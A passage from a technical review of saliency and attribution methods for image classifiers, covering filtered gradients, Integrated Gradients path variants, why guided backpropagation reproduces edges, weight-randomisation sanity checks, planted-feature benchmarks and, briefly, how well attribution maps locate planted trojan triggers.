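Muzellec and colleagues used random maps to test whether the score simply favours smooth maps. A smooth blob in a random place scored −0.02, and the same values scattered over single pixels scored 0.04, so smoothness alone does not raise the score. The filtered gradient must therefore contain real information about which regions matter. But the test with random blobs can't rule out that a smooth map in the right place could still have an unfair advantage. Deletion guided by a smooth map removes whole connected areas, while deletion guided by a speckled map removes isolated pixels, and what was there can still be inferred from their neighbours.

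A second measure, μFidelity, deletes random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the model's score matches their total attribution. Filtering barely changed the vanilla gradient's μFidelity (0.40 before, 0.39 after). This measure has the opposite bias and favors scattered maps, with scattered random maps scoring 0.31 and smooth random ones 0.14.

The gains are limited evidence about the cause of the noise, because a low-pass filter removes fine patterns whether they come from max-pooling, jumps at ReLU borders or irrelevant features. Muzellec and colleagues also tried filtering the finished map instead of the gradient. For the vanilla gradient this worked just as well, again raising the score from 0.18 to 0.28, so the improvement doesn't depend on treating the noise at its supposed source. For SmoothGrad, filtering the gradient worked better (0.37 against 0.32), but that advantage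 may depend on details of the test. When they filled deleted pixels with random noise instead of zeros, filtering the gradient raised SmoothGrad's score only from 0.18 to 0.21.

Muzellec and colleagues attribute the small gains on ViT to its lack of max-pooling and its smoother gradients, which supports their account of convolutional networks. But the vanilla gradient scores only 0.09 on ViT, half its score on ResNet50, so something other than pooling must be lowering the score.

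They also make a stronger claim, that the high frequencies are uninformative. They used the gradient to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly, and found that the filtered gradient predicted nearly as well as the original and better than zeros, shuffled gradients or random noise. This result depends on which changes one tries. If every pixel changes by the same amount, only the sum of the gradient counts, and a low-pass filter leaves that sum alone. At the other extreme, let $r$ be exactly the part that the filter removes, and change the image by a small multiple $\eta r$. For a sharp cut-off,

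$$\text{predicted change} = \eta\, r \cdot \nabla_\sigma S = 0, \qquad \text{actual change} \approx \eta\, \lVert r \rVert^2$$

where $\nabla_\sigma S$ is the filtered gradient. The network does respond to the fine pattern, and the filtered gradient misses the response completely. Photographs seldom differ by such a pattern, so discarding it may well give a better account of why the network said "dog". It gives a worse account of what the network is sensitive to, which matters to anyone who wants to know how a tiny, deliberate change to the image could alter the output.

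### Changing the path of integration

Two other methods, both variants of Integrated Gradients, leave the gradient as it is and choose more carefully where to compute it. Guided Integrated Gradients, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, avoids places where irrelevant pixels have large gradients. At each step, it moves only the 10 per cent of unfinished pixels with the smallest derivatives towards their final values, leaving those with large derivatives until later, rather than brightening all pixels together.

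To test it without relying on human annotations, they used closed paths. Start at an image $A$, go to two random points $B$ and $C$, and return to $A$. Nothing has changed at the end, so they argue that every pixel's attribution should be zero. Their proof is that each closed path has a reverse that cancels it, so the average over all closed paths is zero for every pixel. They ran 50 random paths on each of 200 ImageNet images and measured the mean squared error, here in units of $10^{-7}$:

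| Network | Integrated Gradients | Guided Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Inception | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| ResNet | 6.7 | 1.9 |

The error falls by a factor of between 3.6 and 5.2, but it is less clear that the error measures noise. For the smooth function $f = x_1 x_2$, applying Integrated Gradients along straight lines from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, then to $(1,1)$, and back to $(0,0)$ gives $x_1$ a total of −½ and $x_2$ a total of +½. These sum to zero, as completeness requires, but each is nonzero only because the two inputs interact. A method can also reduce the squared error by producing smaller attributions overall, which Guided Integrated Gradients may do because it prefers steps with small derivatives.

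The gains are more modest when the maps are compared with human annotations. On ImageNet with a ResNet, the new path raised the score from 0.669 to 0.711. Combining ordinary Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad raised it to 0.781, and Grad-CAM reached 0.755. A plain edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, scored 0.611, not far below the vanilla gradient's 0.650. On Open Images, another collection of photographs, the edge detector scored 0.606 and the vanilla gradient 0.505. A map can therefore score higher on this measure just by following the outlines in the photograph.

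Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, order the path from baseline to image by scale. They use singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, ranked by how much of the difference each one accounts for. The first few patterns give the broad layout of the picture, and the last ones give fine texture and noise. Their path introduces the large patterns first and lets successive ones overlap, so that the image changes gradually. They argue that adding fine detail before there is a recognisable object produces erratic gradients, which are then included in the sum of gradients along the path.

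The ImageNet results are differences between insertion and deletion test scores, similar to Muzellec and colleagues' faithfulness score. Blur Integrated Gradients, the strongest of the older methods here, starts from a blurred image and sharpens it.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
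| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The two methods that go from coarse to fine come first and second on all three networks. The order is less stable on smaller data sets. With ResNet18, Blur Integrated Gradients led on pet photographs, and two older methods led on flowers. Spectral Integrated Gradients also did best in a retraining test on CIFAR-10, where deleting half the pixels lowered accuracy to about 30 per cent. It takes about 16 per cent longer than ordinary Integrated Gradients.

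The order of the path clearly affects these scores, but the reason is not yet known. At each step, the attribution is the gradient multiplied by the change in the image, and a new path alters both. The total could improve because the gradients are cleaner or because the image changes fall in more useful places. The paper warns that its path is optimal only for rebuilding the image, which does not guarantee faithfulness.

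Neither method reduces the noise in the vanilla gradient, because all of these paths end at the same photograph, where the gradient is unchanged. The improvements show that Integrated Gradients accumulates avoidable noise along the path to the image, which is separate from the noise in the gradient at the image itself.

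## Why guided backpropagation draws edges

Guided backpropagation runs back through the same ReLUs, pooling windows and strides as the vanilla gradient, yet its maps look clean, with fur, whiskers and outlines on a nearly empty background. The only difference in the computation is the extra condition at each ReLU, which blocks negative backward signals. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) found that in an untrained network this condition partly reconstructs the input image, and that the reconstruction is nearly the same for every class.

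### A picture from random weights

Their basic network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Let $y_1, \dots, y_J$ be the patches of the image that the filters cover, $w_1, \dots, w_N$ the filters, and $V_{ij}$ the weight from filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the chosen logit:

$$S = \sum_{j}\sum_{i} V_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

All the weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The backward pass sends the following signal to patch $j$, and the map adds up these signals wherever patches overlap:

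$$g_j = \sum_i h(V_{ij})\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}(w_i \cdot y_j > 0)$$

For the vanilla gradient, $h(V) = V$. For guided backpropagation, $h(V) = \max(V, 0)$.

A random filter is equally likely to point in any direction, so the filters average to zero. But the ReLU in the forward pass keeps only those with $w_i \cdot y_j > 0$, which lie on the same side as the patch, and these do not average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

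The active filters therefore add up to a copy of the patch. The class weights that multiply the filters determine whether this copy remains. In guided backpropagation the weights are never negative and average $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the copy remains, whereas in the vanilla gradient they average zero, so the copy cancels out and leaves only noise.

This can be checked by hand with a patch of two pixels. Suppose the patch is $(2, 1)$ and eight filters point in all directions: $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Only $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are active, and they sum to $(3, 1)$, which is about 8 degrees from the patch's direction. If each class weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, then averaged over all draws, guided backpropagation returns half of the sum, $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the vanilla gradient returns $(0, 0)$.

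Any single draw deviates from its average, so the reconstruction needs many filters. The copy grows in proportion to $N$, while the random part grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. Nie and colleagues estimate that an error of $\epsilon$ requires roughly $p/\epsilon^2$ filters, where $p$ is the number of values in a filter. For a 3-by-3 filter on a colour image and an error of 0.1, that is thousands of filters at most.

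Local connections matter because they keep $p$ small. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit covers the whole image, so $p$ is 150,528 for a standard photograph instead of 27. Nie and colleagues compared the two designs on a photograph of a tabby cat. The guided map showed the cat when the convolutional network had 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels. A fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units gave only noise, and even 70,000 hidden units on an image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. The formula alone would not predict that last result, because 70,000 units for 12,288 inputs is a better ratio than 64 filters for 147. Overlap between patches probably helps the convolutional network, since its filters moved in steps of two and each pixel lies in about a dozen patches.

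Deconvolution fails in this basic network because it keeps the positive class weights but ignores which filters were active, so the filters average to zero. Adding max-pooling fixes this, because the pooling switches mostly point to positions where the filter was active. The maps from a randomly initialised VGG16 fit this account, since guided backpropagation and deconvolution both reproduced fine detail of the cat, while the vanilla gradient gave noise.

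The proof also assumes that all patches have the same norm. Without that assumption, the formula divides each patch by its own norm, which strengthens dim parts of the image relative to bright ones. The result is still a picture of the input, but with its local brightness evened out.

### From the whole image to its outlines

Guided backpropagation recovers the whole image when the weights are random, so the outlines must come from training. Filters in the first layer of a trained network mostly respond to edges. A flat patch of sky activates few of them, and where none are active, no gradient reaches the pixels. Later convolutional layers remove more patches in the same way. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery.

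They tested this by loading trained weights into VGG16 from the first layer up to a chosen layer and leaving the rest random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more background disappeared. Adding the trained fully connected layers made almost no difference, although those layers turn the features into class scores. They also randomised one layer at a time in a trained network. Randomising the first convolutional layer blurred the map, randomising a middle one left it clean but with much of the background, and randomising one near the end changed little. These are judgements by eye on a handful of photographs, but the differences are large.

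A simpler mechanism produces edges even without the guided rule. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) analyses a network that applies one 3-by-3 filter, then a ReLU, and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near an edge.

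If a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and each unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{i+1} - x_i)$, the differences are 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, so only one unit is active. The gradient of the sum of the outputs is 0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0, which marks only the step. Guided backpropagation gives the same result, because every backward signal reaching a ReLU here is +1. The vanilla gradient can therefore draw edges too, as long as the backward signals all have the same sign. In a deep classifier they have mixed signs, which breaks up the outline, and guided backpropagation removes the negative ones.

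Guided backpropagation maps strongly resemble the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues ran an ordinary edge detector on photographs and compared the output with attribution maps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone who sees an outlined bird labelled "bird" will readily take the outline as the reason for the label. However, Nie and colleagues made the same comparison with a detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour, and found that guided backpropagation left out some of the background that the detector kept. The map therefore depends on the trained convolutional filters, but only a little on the class.

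### Why the class makes so little difference

For trained networks, Nie and colleagues explain this using the first fully connected layer of VGG16, where the weights into two randomly chosen units have nearly identical histograms. They infer that the guided map is about the same for every unit in the layer, so the map for any class logit only combines near-copies of one picture. This inference is loose, because weight vectors such as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have identical histograms but select different inputs. The experiments therefore support the claim better than this argument does.

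In the largest experiment, they computed maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two maps, which was much larger for the vanilla gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. In another experiment, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The vanilla gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

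Both experiments show that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the class. They are weaker evidence in favour of the vanilla gradient, because a map can depend on the class without showing anything true about it. The vanilla gradient's maps for two classes were also far apart in a randomly initialised VGG16, which has not been trained on any classes, because two unrelated patterns of noise are always far apart. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient can change considerably under faint noise that leaves the prediction unchanged.

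Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, describe a more general way in which backward rules lose the class. They start with the $z^+$-rule, which several attribution methods use, including one variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), a family of methods that passes the value of the logit back through the network in shares. Under the $z^+$-rule, each unit divides what it receives among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. Each layer then amounts to multiplication by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $C = c\gamma^T$, apart from some special cases. For any signal $v$,

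$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^T v)$$

and since $\gamma^T v$ is a single number, the result always has the direction of $c$. Heatmaps discard the overall scale, so every class gets the same map.

Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its signal to one unit below and one third to the other. The signal for "dog" starts as $(1, 0)$ and the signal for "cat" as $(0, 1)$. Cosine similarity is 1 for signals with the same direction and 0 for signals at right angles.

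| Layers passed | Dog signal | Cat signal | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.667) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) | 0.976 |
| 4 | (0.506, 0.494) | (0.494, 0.506) | 0.9997 |

After four layers, the two maps differ by about 1%. Negative entries in the matrix can prevent this convergence. If the dog signal becomes $(0.667, -0.333)$ at the first layer, and every later layer uses the same changed matrix, the two signals stay at right angles at any depth.

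The theorem does not directly cover guided backpropagation, because the guided rule keeps negative weights and applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so a layer no longer acts as a fixed matrix. Sixt and colleagues point this out and refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory. A similar loss still occurs, and one can estimate it for a wide network with random weights. Two unrelated signals have a cosine similarity of 0, and setting their negative entries to zero raises it to $1/\pi$, or 0.32. The next layer's random weights preserve that figure, the next ReLU raises it to 0.49, and the two ReLUs after that raise it to 0.60 and 0.68. Under the vanilla gradient, the similarity stays near zero because both signals pass through the same mask and keep their signs.

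In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt and colleagues measured the loss in trained networks. They replaced the backward signal at a late layer with two random vectors and tracked the cosine similarity between them down to the first layer. They used five random vectors for each of 200 images, on VGG16, ResNet50 and a small CIFAR-10 network. They report that the similarity reached at least 0.99 for all the modified rules they tested except DeepLIFT and the version of LRP equivalent to Input×Gradient in ReLU networks.

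They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. Rules that converge scored very close to 1, and the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it lets positive and negative signals influence each other. It compares the network's activations with those for a reference image and passes back the differences, tracking positive and negative contributions separately. At each linear layer, though, negative contributions that pass through negative weights count as positive in the layers below. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this exchange, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. That experiment is the best evidence that discarding negative signals, as guided backpropagation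 does at every ReLU, causes the loss.

Most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, so a map that doesn't depend on the class still outlines the right object. This may explain why so few people had noticed that guided backpropagation maps don't depend on the class.

### Replacing the weights with random ones

Adebayo and colleagues turned the question into a test that works for any attribution method. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are removed. In their main version, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output, and compared the map after each step with the original. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the other layers as trained.

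They ran the test on Inception v3, in 17 steps, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothing. They compared maps in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute pixel scores
- Spearman rank correlation of the signed pixel scores
- SSIM
- correlation between histograms of local edge directions

They used the last two measures only for ImageNet photographs. To check the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 images to random noise, and all four were near zero.

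When Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network's weights, the maps from vanilla gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so they count both methods as passing their test. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not visibly change, so those methods failed. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray of a child's hand, using a network trained to estimate bone age and then the same network with entirely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

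Other results depended on the measure. For Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute correlation stayed high and the bird in the picture was still visible, because both methods multiply by the image. Grad-CAM's result also depended on the measure, though this gets less attention. Its SSIM stayed among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, throughout the randomisation of Inception v3, so Grad-CAM passes only on the other measures and on how its maps look.

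In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, which leaves accuracy on new images at chance. Vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM maps from these networks differed substantially from those of normally trained networks. The guided backpropagation maps differed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, so a person looking at one would probably accept it as an explanation.

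The finding that guided maps do not change at all, whichever layers are random, is wrong. When Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight test, their guided maps differed from the original ones. They traced the difference to a bug in the original code that left the maps for guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM unchanged when the early layers became random. Guided maps are sensitive to the early layers but insensitive to the later ones, which Nie and colleagues also saw when they loaded trained weights layer by layer. In *When Explanations Lie*, guided backpropagation still failed the test for the later layers. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) also ran the test on ResNet50 in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* and report that guided backpropagation and RectGrad were insensitive to the randomization.

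### What a pass or a failure is worth

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task confounds the test. On MNIST, for example, the white strokes contain everything a trained network could use, and they are also all a random network can respond to. The two networks' maps can therefore overlap even if the attribution method is faithful to both. Using simple tasks they designed, Yona and Greenfeld found that some of the original conclusions may reflect the tasks more than the methods.

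Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) make two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The first is that uninformative maps can score well: a method that returned fresh random noise every time would have a similarity of zero and pass perfectly. The vanilla gradient's pass is therefore weak evidence that its maps are good. Nie and colleagues had already shown that the gradient of a random network is close to noise, so its map would differ from the original regardless of the original's quality.

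The other objection is that a faithful map should not change completely when the weights are randomised from the top. The lower layers stay as they were, and features with large activations there will probably still dominate the output. For example, if $S = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2$ with activations $h_1 = 10$ and $h_2 = 0.1$, replacing $v_1$ and $v_2$ with random weights of +1 or −1 gives contributions of ±10 and ±0.1. The first feature accounts for nearly all of the score in every case, and only its sign is random. A method that measures contributions correctly would keep highlighting the same pixels, and would score worse for doing so if the test used absolute values.

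*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two versions of the test intended to repair it. One averages maps over noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that noisy methods gain less of an advantage. The other uses no similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and checks whether the map becomes more complex, on the grounds that a random network should give a less orderly explanation. Averaging over noisy copies helps only with the first of Binder and colleagues' two objections, because the features in the lower layers still survive.

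The randomisation test has nonetheless become standard. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both versions to networks that locate objects, and Sarpong and Commey still use guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts the failure but argues that these maps represent the input information a network uses for its decision, rather than scores of the inputs. It also cites cases in which such methods revealed that a network had learned to rely on spurious correlations. A map that depends on the convolutional filters and ignores the class could still reveal these, because the filters determine which patterns can reach the output.

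Comparing maps for two classes can show whether guided backpropagation explains a particular class, without relying on the randomisation test. The comparison leaves the trained network intact, so neither objection by Binder and colleagues applies. In photographs with one object, faithful maps for two classes might both highlight that object, but images with two objects avoid this problem.

### Naming the class from the map

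*Grad-CAM* reports a user study with such images. The study used images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of annotated photographs, that contained exactly two of its object categories, such as a cat and a dog. Each map was made for one of the two categories, and the study used two networks, VGG16 and the older AlexNet. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 43 workers answered which of the two categories a map depicted. Each of the four methods was tested on 90 pairs of image and category, with nine answers per map, for a total of 810 answers per method.

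| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% |
| Deconvolution combined with Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

The paper does not state a chance level. If workers had to choose one of the two categories, guessing would score 50 per cent, so guided backpropagation scored slightly below chance and Guided Grad-CAM 11 points above it. If all 810 answers were independent, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, and guided backpropagation's 44.44 per cent would be clearly below chance. But nine people looking at the same map will tend to give the same answer. Treating the 90 maps as the sample raises the standard error to about 5 points. Guided backpropagation's score is then compatible with guessing, and Guided Grad-CAM's is about two standard errors above chance.

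We would expect a score near 50 per cent if the maps showed both animals equally well, whichever one the researchers asked about. The study therefore agrees with the measurements by Nie and colleagues and by Sixt and colleagues. It also shows that the class information in Guided Grad-CAM comes from the Grad-CAM half of the product. Guided Grad-CAM fails the randomisation test, as guided backpropagation does, so a method can fail that test and still carry some information about the class. The study did not include vanilla gradients, and it measured whether people could recognise the class from a map, which they could do even if the map were not faithful to the network.

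In a second study from the same paper, 54 workers saw maps from AlexNet and VGG16 for images that both networks had classified correctly, and judged which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. They rated VGG16, the more accurate network, 1.00 points more reliable with guided backpropagation and 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation alone therefore produced most of the effect, which makes sense if its maps reflect the convolutional filters, since those differ between the two networks.

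## Tests with a planted answer

Nobody knows exactly which pixels an ordinary image classifier relies on, so randomisation tests and user studies can't establish whether a map is correct. Some studies therefore plant a feature in the training data or in the network itself, so that the experimenters know beforehand what a correct map should highlight. These studies reach different conclusions about fine-grained and coarse methods, and much of the difference comes from what was planted and how the maps were scored.

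### Making the model depend on the feature

Suppose a cancer centre stamps the time on its X-rays, a general hospital doesn't, and most of the cancer cases come from the centre. A model trained on images from both could use the timestamp, the signs of disease, or a mixture. If a map leaves out the timestamp, the attribution method may have missed it, or the model may not be using it.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, randomise the labels so that a classifier needs the planted timestamp to be accurate. With two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a timestamp that matches the new label. A classifier that ignores the timestamp has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ that limit is 50 per cent, so a model that is right 95 per cent of the time must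 be using the timestamp. The probability of getting at least 190 of 200 test images right by guessing is about $10^{-44}$.

The model could also use the absence of a mark. Suppose images of one class have a watermark along the top edge and images of the other class have it along the bottom. A model can solve this task by looking only at the top edge. A map that highlights the empty top edge is then correct for an image with the watermark at the bottom. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat every place where a mark could have appeared as part of the correct region.

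This procedure guarantees that nothing outside the region helps the model, but not that the model uses everything inside it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. It also classified both correctly when shown only the objects near the edge, but got one wrong when shown only the central objects. A benchmark that counted both objects as the correct answer would penalise a map for leaving out the one the network ignored. Two training images are an extreme case, but the same thing can happen whenever a planted feature contains more information than the task requires. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand.

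### Following a change in importance

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared pairs of models instead of defining one correct map. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images, each with an object such as a dog pasted into a scene such as a bedroom. Every combination of ten objects and ten scenes appears equally often. They fine-tuned one ResNet50 to recognise the object and another to recognise the scene. On the original scenes, without the pasted objects, the object model's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 per cent, no better than guessing, while the scene model's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent. The object therefore matters far more to the object model, so its pixels should get higher scores in that model's maps than in the scene model's.

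To measure this, they scaled each map to values between 0 and 1, averaged the values over the object, and subtracted the scene model's average from the object model's. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the methods that produce maps, followed by SmoothGrad. The vanilla gradient's difference was small.

Yang and Kim also trained scene models on images in which a dog appeared in every picture of one scene class, of two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests identifies the class, but a dog that appears everywhere carries no information. They measured each model's accuracy on bamboo forests, in per cent, with and without the dog:

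| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog present | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Dog removed | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed the loss of accuracy, while the fine-grained methods' scores changed much less. Guided backpropagation's scores barely changed. Its maps showed the dog's edges no matter how common the dog was, as one would expect from a method that partly reconstructs its input.

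Removing the dog lowers accuracy by 14 to 21 points when it appears in up to six classes and by almost nothing when it appears in seven or more, so the effect looks abrupt rather than gradual. A method can therefore correlate well with the loss of accuracy just by separating the first six models from the last four. That difference in importance is still real, and guided backpropagation's attributions hardly reflected it.

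Zhou and colleagues object that Yang and Kim used altered images, unlike those in the training set, to check what their models rely on. A model might fail to recognize an object on a plain grey background because the image is unfamiliar, not because the model relies on the scenery. The objection is weaker when the object is removed, because that leaves an ordinary, complete scene.

In their own experiments, Zhou and colleagues changed a planted feature's importance through $r$. As $r$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the original image becomes a better guide to the label, and the model can afford to rely less on the planted mark. They used Shapley values to set a minimum for the mark's share of the attribution. A Shapley value is the average of what a feature adds, over all the orders in which one could supply the features. Take $r = 0.8$ and a model with perfect accuracy. Adding the mark first raises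 accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding it after the rest of the image raises accuracy from at most 0.8 to 1. The average gain is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.8)\big] = 0.35$$

out of a total gain of 0.5, so the mark should get at least 70 per cent of the attribution. In general, the minimum is $1.5 - r$.

For watermarks, the vanilla gradient stayed within the permitted range only for images that contained one. The pattern did not appear for the other kinds of mark. These results are weaker evidence against the gradient than they look, because the Shapley values here divide up accuracy over a whole data set, while a gradient measures the sensitivity of one score for one image.

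### Leaving unimportant features alone

Yang and Kim's two other measures test for false positives, or high scores on features that don't matter. One uses the scene model and pairs of images that are identical except for a pasted object. The object carries no information about the scene and hides scenery that does, so the region it covers should get a lower average score with the object than without it. The measure is the share of images for which this holds, and chance level is about 50 per cent. Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient scored highest.

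For the other measure, Yang and Kim started with a picture of a dog and adjusted it slightly until adding it to a scene left the logits almost unchanged. In one example, adding the dog moved the logit vector by a distance of 0.2, compared with the vector's length of 31.9. The dog is visible but barely affects the output, so the average score in its region should stay about the same. They allowed a change of up to 10 per cent. Most methods exceeded that limit in over 80 per cent of images, giving the dog much higher scores. Only Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient did better. The dog stood out clearly in maps from guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

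A map of pure noise would also do well on this second measure. If the region has 10,000 pixels with independent random scores whose standard deviation equals their mean, the region's average varies by only about 1 per cent from image to image, well within the limit. The first measure is better evidence for the vanilla gradient, because random maps would score only 50 per cent on it.

The second measure can also penalise a correct map. If the dog's head adds 3 to a logit and its body subtracts 3, the logit doesn't change, but both contributions are real. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so an accurate map would show the head but not the body. This could partly explain the poor result for Integrated Gradients, though Yang and Kim point to the method's multiplication by the image.

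The vanilla gradient's good result in BAM is consistent with the experiment by Kim, Seo and colleagues in which it gave nonzero scores to a patch of random values. A method can do well in BAM if it gives the object lower scores than the scenery it hides, even if the object's scores are still fairly high. All BAM models are ResNet50s, so the result may not carry over to other architectures.

### Finding the only clue

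It is harder to find a feature when a map has to pick it out from the rest of the image. Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of eight bird species that a network easily confuses and planted one of five marks: a watermark, blurring around the edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks from scratch, each on a pair of similar species, with random labels and a mark on only one of the two classes. About 70 per cent of the networks reached an accuracy of over 95 per cent. For these, they computed the share of the total absolute attribution inside the correct region $F$:

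$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. A correct map should score close to 1, and a random map scores whatever fraction of the image the region covers.

None of the five methods in the study consistently scored close to 1. GradientSHAP, a fine-grained relative of Integrated Gradients that uses many baseline images, did best. On average, it put 69 per cent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, which is less than twice the score of a random map. The vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, which scores segments of an image by switching them on and off, all did worse. Zhou and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation.

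A score near 1 is very hard for a vanilla gradient map to reach. Suppose the region covers 10 per cent of the image and the average gradient is nine times as large inside it as outside. The region would stand out clearly, but its share would be only 50 per cent, because the small values outside add up to just as much. Training gives the network no reason to use the pixels outside, but it doesn't force the derivatives there to be zero. The score therefore depends more on how much of the gradient lies outside the region than on whether a person could find the mark.

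The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and predicts the other class by default. The derivative might then be small in the empty region, because a tiny change to a few pixels doesn't create a watermark. They also tracked the maps during training. The network must rely more on the mark as accuracy rises, but only GradientSHAP with watermarks showed a consistently rising share of attribution.

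### Trojan triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong class. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted trojans in ImageNet classifiers by adding triggers to a small fraction of the training images and changing their labels. One trigger, for example, was a smiley emoji, which caused a network to classify 95.8 per cent of validation images as bullfrogs when it was added to them. Each of these triggers was a 64-by-64-pixel patch with blurred edges, placed at random in a 224-by-224 image. One in every 3,000 training images had such a patch.

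They applied 16 attribution methods to a ResNet50 and a VGG19 with the same patch trojans. For 100 images with triggers, they computed the correlation between each map and a mask that was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. They also ran an edge detector as a baseline.

Most methods struggled to beat the edge detector, and only occlusion did so consistently. Casper and colleagues name five others that beat it on average, by relatively modest margins. Four of these alter the input and record the effect. The fifth is the vanilla gradient, the only one they name of the study's ten gradient-based methods. They do not name guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or Input×Gradient. The study did not include plain Grad-CAM.

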